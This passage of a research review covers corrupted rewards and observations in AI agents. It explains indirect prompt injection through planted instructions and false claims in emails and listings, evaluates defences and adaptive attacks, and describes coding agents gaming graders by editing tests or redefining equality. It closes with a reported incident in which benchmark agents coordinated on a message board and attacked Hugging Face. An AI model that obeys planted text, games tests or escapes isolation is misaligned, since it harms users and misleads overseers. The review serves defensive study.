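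Training against an attacker can help when the attacker's budget is uncertain. In experiments with repeated single choices, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found that larger budgets caused more regret for standard learners, while a model trained against an attacker with a budget of 1 also resisted attackers with budgets of 3 and 5.

All these guarantees are useful only if *C* stays small compared with *T*. Someone who submits fake passenger ratings for a few days adds only a limited amount to *C*. But if someone controls 1 per cent of all ratings for as long as the system is learning, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and the average loss per episode may never reach zero, however long the agent trains.

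## How can language-model agents withstand text planted by attackers?

An agent built on a language model gets most of its observations as text, such as web pages, emails and tool results. Anyone who can write part of that text can try to steer the agent. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it serves the email's sender, who never had access to the model, its settings or the user's request. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain *indirect prompt injection*. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation.

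Indirect prompt injection is third-party corruption of the agent's observations. The user is honest, and the agent gains nothing by forwarding the passport number, just as the car with the spoofed GPS gained nothing by driving to the wrong address. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had a flaw of this kind that let an attacker use an email to extract private data without the user clicking on anything.

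### One field can change the whole plan

Defences based on the state-adversarial MDP mostly assume that the false observation is close to the true one. Text has no comparable measure of closeness, because a single added sentence can give an agent a different task.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) limits where attackers can write, but not how much they can change the meaning. The attacker controls one component of a tool result, such as the body of an email or one field of a product listing, and can put any text there that has the right data type. Everything else stays the same.

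A smoothness penalty would therefore be hard to apply to language-model agents. An agent that hardly reacted to changes in any one field would resist planted text, but it would also miss a change in a flight's departure time.

Planted text also continues to influence an agent after it is first read, because most agents reread all earlier tool results before each decision. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), attacks on undefended agents in tasks with four tool calls succeeded 61 per cent of the time when the planted text came with the first result, 15 per cent with the second, 6 per cent with the third and never with the fourth.

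### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Kariyappa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. On the platform, Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and Attacker Noodles is rated 3.9. The owner of Attacker Noodles can't edit the ratings but controls the "tags" field, which is meant for short descriptions of the food.

The owner might use that field to tell the agent to ignore other restaurants. A guardrail, here a second language model that reviews each proposed action, can detect that the instruction came from the listing and not from the user, and block it. Or the owner might write there that the platform now rates the restaurant 4.9. If the agent relies on this claim, it orders from Attacker Noodles, and the guardrail approves the order because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

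Attackers can plant instructions meant to replace the user's task, or they can plant false information. In the second case, which Kariyappa and colleagues call a state-corruption attack, the agent still pursues the user's task but acts on a false belief. Its action would be correct if the belief were true. Looking for commands in the text does not help against this attack, because the text contains none.

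### Some instructions in tool results are legitimate

One simple defence against planted instructions is to treat tool results purely as information and never act on instructions in them. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that some existing defences teach models something close to this rule, and that it stops them from finishing their work. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and tells it to finish the whole task by itself. The change requires a verification code. The original model retrieves the code with its tools and completes the change, but a model trained to resist planted instructions stops and asks the user for the code.

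Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to a one-sided training signal. Training repeatedly discourages the model from following planted instructions but gives it much less reason to follow legitimate ones from the same tools, so the model can easily learn to refuse both.

Sometimes users even tell an agent to follow whatever instructions it finds. If a user says "complete the to-do list in this file", an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. He and colleagues exclude such cases from their tests because the user has authorised whatever the file contains.

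It would be better to judge an instruction by its *provenance*, meaning who wrote it and how it reached the agent, but tools often discard that information. A browser tool may join an article, its advertisements and its readers' comments into one string of text. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) assumes the same loss of information in its collection of 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work, where legitimate and planted content appear in the same field. A monitor therefore can't separate them by source and has to judge the content and what the agent does next.

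A simple classifier that used only surface features caught 88 per cent of the attacks in which the agent abandoned the user's task for good. It caught only 8 per cent of those in which the agent took one or two steps for the attacker and then returned to the user's task, and 23 per cent of those in which the agent acted on the planted text some steps after reading it. The collection also includes harmless content that resembles an attack, which fooled the language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to screen their data. In real systems the source of a text can be clearer, since a mail program can often authenticate a sender and pass the result to the agent.

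### Training the model to act as if the planted text were absent

Dhouib and colleagues' own method, RAISED, tries to make a model resist planted text without losing its willingness to follow legitimate guidance:

1. A frozen copy of the model invents small tasks that require tools, including some that it can complete only by following guidance in a tool result. It then solves them, and a program checks the outcome.
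2. The frozen copy writes planted text and inserts it into some of the tool results. It does this without access to the user's request.
3. A second copy trains on these records, both with and without the planted text. In both cases its target is the set of probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each possible next word when the planted text was absent.

In slightly simplified form, training minimises

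Σᵢ KL(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*(· | *h*ᵢ′)).

Here *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution for word *i* without planted text, and *p* is the trained copy's distribution given the history *h*ᵢ′, which may contain planted text. Like the smoothness penalty for robots, this one penalises the difference between behaviour on true and corrupted observations. But it covers only the inserted text, so the model can still respond to everything else in a tool result.

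The table shows results, in percentages, for Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, where outside content may include legitimate instructions. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method, and PromptGuard 2 is a filter that classifies incoming text.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack |
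|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 60.0 |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.0 | 45.6 |
| RAISED | 1.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 60.0 |

The filter more than halved successful attacks on AgentDojo, but agents under attack also finished far fewer of their users' tasks. An agent that gives up early is hard to hijack, so attack success means little without a measure of useful work. SecAlign++ reduced useful work by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, which would be expected if it makes models less likely to follow legitimate instructions. RAISED reduced useful work by less than 2 points on either benchmark.

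A stronger open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, started with an attack success rate of only 5.8 per cent on AgentDojo, and RAISED reduced it to 0.9 per cent. All these attacks were *static*, meaning that nobody adjusted them to the defended model.

### Testing what caused an action

AttriGuard leaves the model unchanged and tests each tool call before it runs. Its premise is that a legitimate call follows from the user's request, while outside text supplies only facts and details. A call that depends on the persuasive force of outside text is therefore probably not legitimate.

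1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending a message.
2. Another language model rewrites the outside text to weaken its force as a command while keeping its content. It turns data that looks like a tool call into ordinary prose, for example, and changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The agent receives the same request and the same record of its own past actions, but with the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again.
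4. If an equivalent call appears, AttriGuard lets the original one run. If not, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

The rerun keeps the agent's past actions fixed because two unconstrained runs could diverge for harmless reasons. The call that the agent finally executes comes from the original text, so rewriting errors can't corrupt its details.

The ideal quantity behind the test is the *control effect* of the outside text on a call *c*:

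log P(*c* | original text) − log P(*c* | rewritten text).

Suppose an agent proposes a bank transfer with probability 0.9 after reading an email and 0.01 after reading the rewritten version. The control effect is log 90, or about 4.5. If the user had asked for the transfer, both probabilities would be high and the effect close to zero. These probabilities are usually unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard checks whether the agent proposes the same call in a single rerun.

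He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with 882 attack cases for each of four static attack styles. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5 per cent against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded. How well AttriGuard works depends on the strength of its rewriting. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, 12 per cent of attacks succeeded when the rewriting only turned structured data into prose.

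AttriGuard interferes with useful work mainly by raising false alarms. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama completed about 20 per cent fewer tasks with AttriGuard, apparently because its choices varied from one run to the next even without an attack.

AttriGuard would probably not catch the false restaurant rating, because its rewriting deliberately preserves factual claims. The 4.9 rating would remain, and the agent would choose Attacker Noodles again in the rerun. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as those that bias a paper review, because there is no tool call to test.

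### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Developers can also build a system so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses actions. In CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), one model plans all the steps from the user's request before any outside text comes in. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts values from that text, and rules enforced outside both models limit where those values may go. If the user asks the system to send an invoice total to an accountant, an instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan.

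But the plan also can't adapt to legitimate surprises, such as a website asking for a verification code. He and colleagues compared CaMeL with AttriGuard on AgentDojo. Completion rates are for tasks without an attack, and times are averages for runs under one of the attack styles.

| Defence | Gemini: tasks done | Gemini: time | Llama: tasks done | Llama: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 11 s | 59.8% | 14 s |
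| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 32 s | 54.4% | 41 s |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 165 s | 37.0% | 105 s |

CaMeL also stopped every static attack, but its task completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's on both models. A competing system's developers ran these tests of CaMeL, although they used its recommended configuration. AttriGuard's apparent gain on Gemini is nine tasks out of 92.

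AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, keeps the separation but lets the main agent keep planning as it works. For each tool call, the main agent starts a worker agent, which reads the raw result in isolation. The worker may return only values in a format set in advance, and an ordinary program checks that format. For example, a worker that opens the inbox for a verification code might be allowed to return only six digits. Any planted instruction stays with the worker, so the main agent doesn't reread it before every later decision.

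On AgentDojo, this isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19 per cent. Adding a model that checks the workers' tool calls and another that cleans suspicious text lowered it to 0.78 per cent. Without an attack, the defended agents completed 64.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 63.5 per cent for undefended agents. Separation therefore doesn't have to reduce useful work as much as it did in He and colleagues' tests of CaMeL. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 4.25 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

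*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates a checker, rather than the agent, from raw outside text. The agent reads everything and proposes a tool call. The checker reviews the call using the system's instructions, the user's request and a structured summary of earlier calls. It checks whether this assistant should be using that tool at all, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a call fails, the checker explains why and the agent can correct it once, but the corrected call runs without a second check.

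Ying and colleagues chose this design for AgentVisor because models often recognise planted instructions when asked about them, yet still follow them while using tools. Nik Khah found a similar gap between diagnosis and choice in the button game. AgentVisor lowered attack success to 0.65 per cent and reduced useful work by 1.45 per cent on average. But the tests used only hand-written attack templates, and six of the seven indirect ones succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time even without a defence.

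Separation protects better against planted instructions than against planted falsehoods. A field restricted to six digits cannot contain a command, but an attacker can still supply the wrong digits.

### Screening claims by who made them

PIPES, the system by Kariyappa and colleagues, is designed for planted falsehoods as well. Before the agent receives a tool result, PIPES checks whether each part contains the kind of information it should and whether that information contradicts a more trusted source. The false rating in the restaurant's tags fails both checks, because tags should describe food and the rating contradicts the platform's own rating field, which is more authoritative. PIPES would reject the claim even if it were true, since a restaurant has no authority to announce the platform's ratings.

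For structured results such as listings, the developers specify in advance who controls each text field and what belongs there. A program checks fields with fixed formats, such as numbers, and a language model assesses the rest. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES uses the agent's recent actions to infer what to expect. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, an email from someone else with different instructions doesn't fit. In the experiments, when a part failed, PIPES removed all of it.

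Kariyappa and colleagues let an automated attacker read the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts, and revise its text up to ten times per case. Across six sets of tasks, the defence reduced average attack success against Gemma 4 31B from 84.7 to 2.3 per cent, while the completion score without attacks rose from 90.6 to 92.5 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, attack success fell from 21.6 to 1.1 per cent.

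With Gemma, the guardrail that reviews actions let through about 39 per cent of attacks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking tasks, but only 3 per cent of those in AgentDyn. In the first group, the attacker often wants the agent to make a slightly different purchase, which is presumably harder to recognise as unauthorised.

PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the owner of Attacker Noodles paid people to post five-star reviews, the platform's own rating would rise, and PIPES would accept it. Detecting the inflated rating requires independent evidence. Kariyappa and colleagues point to work by Schlichtkrull (2025) on research agents that compare a document with others before accepting it. The cross-checking theorem for corrupt rewards suggests that this can work when most of the independent reports are honest. The tests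 by Kariyappa and colleagues also leave out attackers who control several fields at once.

### Static tests overstate robustness

Tests with static attacks show how well a defence handles attacks that already exist. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the text until an attack succeeds. He and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of each defence, feedback on what the defence had blocked, and 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an attack succeeded. PIGuard, PromptArmor and MELON are detectors, and MetaSecAlign is a training method related to SecAlign++.

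| Model | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 4.9 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 0 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 0 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign | 1.6 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0 | 9.8 |

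MELON and PromptArmor both had perfect scores against static attacks on Gemini, but under adaptive attack one failed in 50 of the 61 cases and the other in 18. Static results are therefore a poor guide to which defence will better withstand adaptive attacks. With 500 attempts instead of 200, MELON failed in 90 per cent of cases, while AttriGuard's failure rate did not change.

AttriGuard's 6.6 per cent is four cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 16 per cent. This test also used a stronger rewriting setting than the main tests, so the completion rates and times reported above come from a slightly weaker version. The attacker in this test knows the user's exact task and watches the agent at work, advantages that someone who plants text on a public web page usually lacks.

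The figures for RAISED and AgentVisor come from static attacks only, so they can be compared with the static column but don't show how either system would do against adaptive attacks. Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys stayed robust against adaptive attackers.

### Figures from the laboratories

AI companies now publish their own injection tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI released on October 7, 2026. GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, which means it failed about one direct test in 10,000 and one indirect test in 35.

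Even a low failure rate can matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 24 different planted messages had an independent 2.87 per cent chance of working, at least one would work about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacks used in a laboratory test may be stronger or weaker than those an agent faces in actual use.

Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages come from different attacks on different tasks, so they don't show which company's model is safer.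 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe newer models that the companies released in November 2026.

Since some attacks still succeed, operators also have to limit what a hijacked agent can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving an agent only the tools its task needs, checking every tool call against the user's permissions in ordinary code, and requiring a person's approval for payments, data exports and the use of credentials.

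## What happens when a remedy meets the wrong failure?

Researchers designed most remedies for one failure. The table shows what nine of them do against all three. In each cell, "experiment" means that someone has tested the claim, "theorem" means that it follows from a proof about an idealised model, and "argument" means that it rests on reasoning alone.

| Remedy | Specification gaming | Tampering | Third-party corruption |
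|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the objective | Works if the repair covers the flaw. Experiment. | Fails: an agent can gain by tampering with a correct reward too. Experiment. | Fails: false observations mislead an agent whose reward is correct. Experiment. |
| Securing the reward process | Fails: a secure grader still applies a bad test. Experiment. | Works while the isolation holds. Experiment. | Partly works: it protects the feedback but not the observations the agent acts on. Argument. |
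| Cross-checking several viewpoints | Fails if every viewpoint repeats the designer's mistake. Theorem. | Partly works: the agent must be unable to falsify most viewpoints. Theorem. | Partly works: the attacker must control only a minority of viewpoints. Theorem. |
| Quantilisation | Partly works if good options far outnumber overrated ones. Theorem. | Partly works if few high-scoring options involve tampering. Theorem. | Partly works if the attacker corrupts few options, and does so in advance. Theorem. |
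| Decoupled approval | Fails: it relies on accurate approval. Argument. | Works if tampering shifts every score equally. Theorem and experiment. | Partly works: it cancels a uniform shift but not a targeted one. Argument. |
| Short-sighted training with approval (MONA) | Partly works: it stops multi-step tricks but not single-step ones. Experiment. | Partly works, for the same reason. Experiment. | Fails: the attacker's motive stays the same. Argument. |
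| Belief-based rewards | Fails: an agent with true beliefs can still have a bad objective. Argument. | Partly works: the agent gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. Argument. | Fails if the attacker convinces the agent. Argument. |
| Smooth policies | Fails: the agent pursues the wrong objective just as faithfully. Argument. | Fails: tampering still pays. Argument. | Partly works: it covers small falsifications only. Theorem and experiment. |
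| Provenance checks | Fails: the flawed objective comes from a trusted source. Argument. | Partly works: it stops unauthorised changes but not permitted ones. Argument. | Partly works: a source entitled to make a claim can still make a false one. Experiment. |

Eleven of the 27 cells rest on argument alone, and only the first row has an experiment in every column.

### A secure grader with a weak test

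Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence, because an agent can cheat on them either by interfering with the grader or by writing an incorrect solution that passes the tests. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, converted 180 tasks from two public benchmarks to SplitBench, a system that keeps the expected answers and the final verdict out of reach of the agent's code. During the conversion, AI agents wrote 429 attacks designed to pass by tampering with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. However, the researchers admitted a converted task to the study only if it rejected all of its attacks, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

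A later test was more independent. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it, once with only a description of SplitBench's design and once with all the grading code. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the 307 it completed, 64 passed:

| Cause of the false pass | Number |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 47 |
| Answers that were already public | 12 |
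| Code that faked the required feature | 3 |
| Mistakes in converting the task | 2 |
| A flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

The weak tests were in 34 of the 180 tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file. The attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million. The file passed, even though SplitBench kept the expected answer secret and reported the test's result accurately.

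When agents had access to the grading code, the share of completed attempts that succeeded by exploiting weak tests roughly doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because the safeguards stopped more of the attempts made without that access. Still, it suggests that designers who publish the grading code because they trust isolation to prevent tampering may make gaming easier.

Houlamy and colleagues also ran the attacker against the original graders. Only 96 attempts ran to completion, and 71 of them passed without solving the task. The researchers regraded the files from those 71 with SplitBench, which rejected 55 and accepted 16. The 16 relied on weak tests or public answers. The attacker was instructed to cheat in all these runs, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

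A simpler protection is to make the test files read-only. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. Read-only files stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefine the equality operator so that every comparison came out true.

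The benefit therefore depended on how each model tended to cheat. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 per cent of their cheating by editing tests, and read-only files worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Another remedy, which let the agent stop and report a faulty task, cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but helped much less with Opus 4.1. A team that had tested either remedy on only one company's models would have misjudged it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

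Hiding the tests altogether reduced cheating to almost zero by either route, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

*EPISTEME* (2026) uses tasks from the same benchmark and checks mechanically whether an agent edited the test file or tailored its code to the faulty test. Researchers can therefore use the same tasks to measure separately how well a defence works against tampering and against gaming.

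### A correct objective and a separate repair

Correcting the objective is an equally narrow remedy. In the REALab apple task, Uesato and colleagues gave the standard agent the true reward as its feedback, and it still tampered in most episodes. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary Pong agent that had trained on the game's real score, and it lost every point once they falsified its view of the screen. Rewriting the reward would not have fixed either failure, because the reward was already correct.

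Sometimes a flawed objective has already shaped the agent's behaviour, and both need repair. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small, 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot and the reward model used to train it. They generated harmful requests and sorted the failures by which part was at fault. In some cases the reward model preferred a harmful answer that the chatbot would not have given, and in others the chatbot gave a harmful answer that the reward model correctly marked down. In the worst cases the chatbot gave a harmful answer and the reward model approved of it.

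The researchers then compared retraining only the chatbot with first repairing the reward model and then retraining the chatbot against it. The table shows the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Repair | Examples used | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% |
| Chatbot only | 3,000 | 86% |
| Reward model, then chatbot | 2,000 | 91% |
| Reward model, then chatbot | 4,000 | 95% |

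Repairing both the chatbot and the reward model worked better even with fewer examples, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage. If the designers retrain only the chatbot, the old reward model still rewards the harmful answers it misjudges. Repairing only the reward model would leave the chatbot at 75 per cent until someone retrained it.

These results concern a wrong objective and a policy trained on it. The harmful requests came directly from the user, and nobody falsified what the chatbot read, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't indicate how the repaired chatbot would handle an instruction planted in an email.

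### Votes and random draws

The cause of the corruption does not affect how well cross-checking and quantilisation work, but its amount and arrangement do, and an outsider can change both.

A majority vote among five independent reports on a state gives the right answer if two are corrupt. If three are corrupt and agree with one another, they win the vote. Everitt and colleagues' theorem would then require at least seven reports.

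Independence matters more than the number of reports. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the errors are independent, three or more reports are false less than 1 per cent of the time. But if all five arrive through one network connection that an attacker controls 10 per cent of the time, the agent gets five matching false reports 10 per cent of the time, and because they agree, it has no reason to doubt them. A car with five GPS receivers has the same problem when someone forges the satellite signals they all use.

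Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent could also identify corrupt viewpoints and exclude them. If three of five are corrupt and the agent identifies two of those by asking about things it already knows, the two accurate reports outnumber the remaining corrupt one. This should help with a sensor that makes errors about everything. But an attacker could answer every test question truthfully and lie only about the question that matters.

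Quantilisation becomes less useful as more states become corrupt. With 100 states, of which 4 are corrupt, and a threshold of 0.8, the agent draws from at least 20 states that score 0.8 or more, and the bound on its average regret is 0.36. If 40 are corrupt, the best threshold falls to about 0.37, because a higher one would leave too few uncorrupted states to draw from. The agent then draws from at least 63 states, up to 40 of which may be worthless, and the bound rises to about 0.86. A broken sensor might affect four states, but someone who has broken into the server that stores the rewards could probably falsify 40 as easily as four.

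The bound also assumes that the corruption is in place before the random draw and does not change afterwards. Suppose nine of ten options are good and the tenth is worthless but has a forged high score. A single draw gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of a good option. But an agent that keeps learning would probably discard its option and draw again if the score fell sharply. An attacker could exploit this by reporting a score of zero whenever the agent draws a good option, until it draws the worthless one. The attacker never has to falsify more than two options at once, yet the agent always ends up with the worthless one. The simple quantiliser is not vulnerable to this because it never draws again, but that also means it can't correct a bad draw.

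### Targeted approval and convincing falsehoods

Decoupled approval works only if tampering affects all scores alike. Suppose the true approval is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one. If something adds 2 to every score, the agent sees 3 and 2, and the good action still scores higher. If an outsider adds 2 only when the question concerns the bad action, the agent sees 1 and 2 and learns to prefer the bad one. Choosing the question independently of the action taken does not prevent this, because the outsider can read the question.

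The outsider doesn't have to intercept every question. If he adds 2 to a fraction *f* of the scores for the bad action, its average score is 2*f*, which exceeds 1 once *f* is above one half. He could also replace every score with the same number, which would not make the agent prefer the bad action but would prevent it from learning anything from the scores.

An agent's self-aggrandizing actions break the same assumption, but they may be a rare accident of the task. An outsider would target the scores deliberately, and the experiments by Uesato and colleagues did not include one. The method also does not correct the approval itself, so a supervisor who cares only about speed would train a fast and dangerous car even without tampering.

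Belief-based rewards have a similar weakness. Suppose an agent's reward equals its confidence that there is a diamond in the goal area. Before looking, it is 50 per cent confident. Its camera shows a diamond whenever one is there, and otherwise only if someone has put a picture of one on the lens.

If the agent put the picture there, it knows that it would see a diamond either way. Its confidence stays at 50 per cent and it has gained nothing. Now suppose an outsider put the picture there while the agent was switched off, and the agent thinks that such interference has only a 1 per cent chance. After seeing a diamond, its confidence is

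0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The agent earns almost the full reward for an empty goal area and has no reason to fetch a diamond. The remedy works against tampering because the agent knows what it did to its own camera, but it doesn't know what an outsider did. An agent that expected more interference would be less confident, but it would also doubt more of its accurate observations.

### Remedies for outsiders against the other two failures

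The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for smooth policies holds for any reward function, including a badly chosen one. If a car's reward depends only on speed, a smooth policy protects the car's speed. The smoothness penalty also raised some robots' scores when nobody was attacking. With a badly chosen reward, the same improvement would have made the robots better at the wrong task.

Smoothness doesn't make tampering less profitable either, because an agent can walk to the fake-diamond tile just as smoothly as to a real diamond.

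A provenance check helps when a restaurant owner claims to report the platform's rating. It helps much less when a coding agent is allowed to edit a project's tests, as many are because new features need new tests. If the agent deletes a failing test, the record correctly shows that someone with permission made the change.

Edits like this can also be hard to judge by their content. In ordinary runs, with no instructions to cheat, Houlamy and colleagues found 12 cases in which SplitBench and the original grader disagreed because an agent had changed the tests to fit its own code or had added tests that did not compile. Some of these edits may have been innocent. SplitBench always ran the benchmark's own tests, which removed the effect of the agent's write access but did not establish the agent's motive.

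### Defences tried on more than one kind of corruption

Several recent papers test one method on more than one kind of false data, though none covers all three failures. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) corrupts observations, actions, rewards and the way the environment responds. All of these are errors in the data, so the tests don't cover the case where the data accurately record a badly chosen reward.

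*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) comes closer to testing a remedy against the wrong failure. It adds false rewards to simulated robots to represent tampering or a sensor fault. A robot arm receives a one-time bonus of 50 after spending 15 consecutive frames in a small region. A four-legged robot gets a bonus when it hits the ground hard while moving fast, as if the impact had overloaded its motion sensor. In both cases, the robot's own behaviour triggers the false reward. An outsider could supply a false reward whatever the robot did, so a defence could pass these tests and still be open to that attack.

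Some earlier defences can fail when an adversary falsifies states as well as rewards. Maity and Mitra's algorithm trims extreme reward readings, which works only if the learner knows which state each reading belongs to. If the state is false, the learner assigns a genuine reward to the wrong state, where it may look ordinary. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gives the first guarantee for Q-learning when an adversary can corrupt both. Each observed reward and next state has a fixed probability, below one half, of being false. The learner updates its estimates only after collecting a batch of experience, and however long it trains, an error remains that grows with the corruption probability. Success is still measured by the reward the designer specified, so the guarantee does not cover gaming.

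A misapplied remedy can also do harm. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that several defences reduced performance more than the attacks they were meant to stop. In a highway-driving task, the attacks barely affected an agent trained with the algorithm SAC. Two defences, one that clips unusual observations and one that tries to detect attacks, made the agent perform substantially worse, apparently because they distorted observations it had been handling well. An engineer who mistook a badly chosen reward for an attack on the sensors, and added one of these defences, could therefore degrade the agent's observations while leaving the bad objective in place.

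## How can one tell which failure occurred?

Engineers have to diagnose a failure before they can choose a remedy. The formal models suggest a two-step test, which combines ideas from several papers. None of the papers proposes the test in this form, and nobody has validated it as a whole.

### Restore the settings, then replace the agent

A self-driving car's reward depends on the state of the world, the sensor settings (θᴼ) and the reward settings (θᴿ). An investigator can change the settings and the agent separately:

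1. Restore the sensor and reward settings to what the designer intended, and recalculate the score for everything the agent actually did. If the agent still scores well without having done the task, the objective is flawed.
2. If the score collapses, something had corrupted the sensors, the data or the reward program. Recreate the conditions at the start of the incident and put a harmless baseline agent in the same place. If the corruption appears again, an outsider or a fault caused it. If it doesn't, the agent did.

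| Car | Score with the settings restored | Baseline driver in the same place | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for speed | Still high | Not needed | Specification gaming |
| Exploits a bug in its GPS receiver | No reward, because it never arrived | Receiver shows the true position | Tampering |
| Receives forged GPS signals | No reward, because it never arrived | Receiver shows a false position | Outsider or fault |

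A worn-out receiver would give the same results as forged signals. The engineers can tell the two apart by fitting a new receiver. If it also shows the wrong position, the error comes from outside the car.

Sometimes restoring the settings lowers the score but still leaves it higher than the agent deserves. In that case, the objective is flawed and something has also corrupted the score, so the investigator needs both steps. If the passenger has to confirm each arrival, forged signals send the car to the wrong place and it scores nothing. There is then no undeserved score to explain, so the investigator can go straight to the baseline driver.

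The settings the designer intended may differ from the ones the engineers shipped. The GPS receiver had its bug from the start, so replaying the trip with the original software would produce another false arrival, and the engineers would wrongly blame the objective. They have to replay the trip with a receiver that reports the true position. This test only works if someone knows what the designer intended, and sometimes nobody does.

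The baseline driver also has to face the same conditions as the original car. A thief who forges signals only for lorries with valuable cargo would ignore an empty test car, and the engineers would wrongly blame the driving software. If they had recorded the original radio signals, they could avoid this mistake by playing them back to the baseline driver.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and submit a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about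 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board.

The agents did several different things, which need separate diagnoses.

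In step 1, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task without a break-in. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks. This points to a flawed objective, because the instructions ruled out routes other than the intended one, but the scorer, working as OpenAI had set it up, would have accepted them. METR did not establish what the agents finally submitted.

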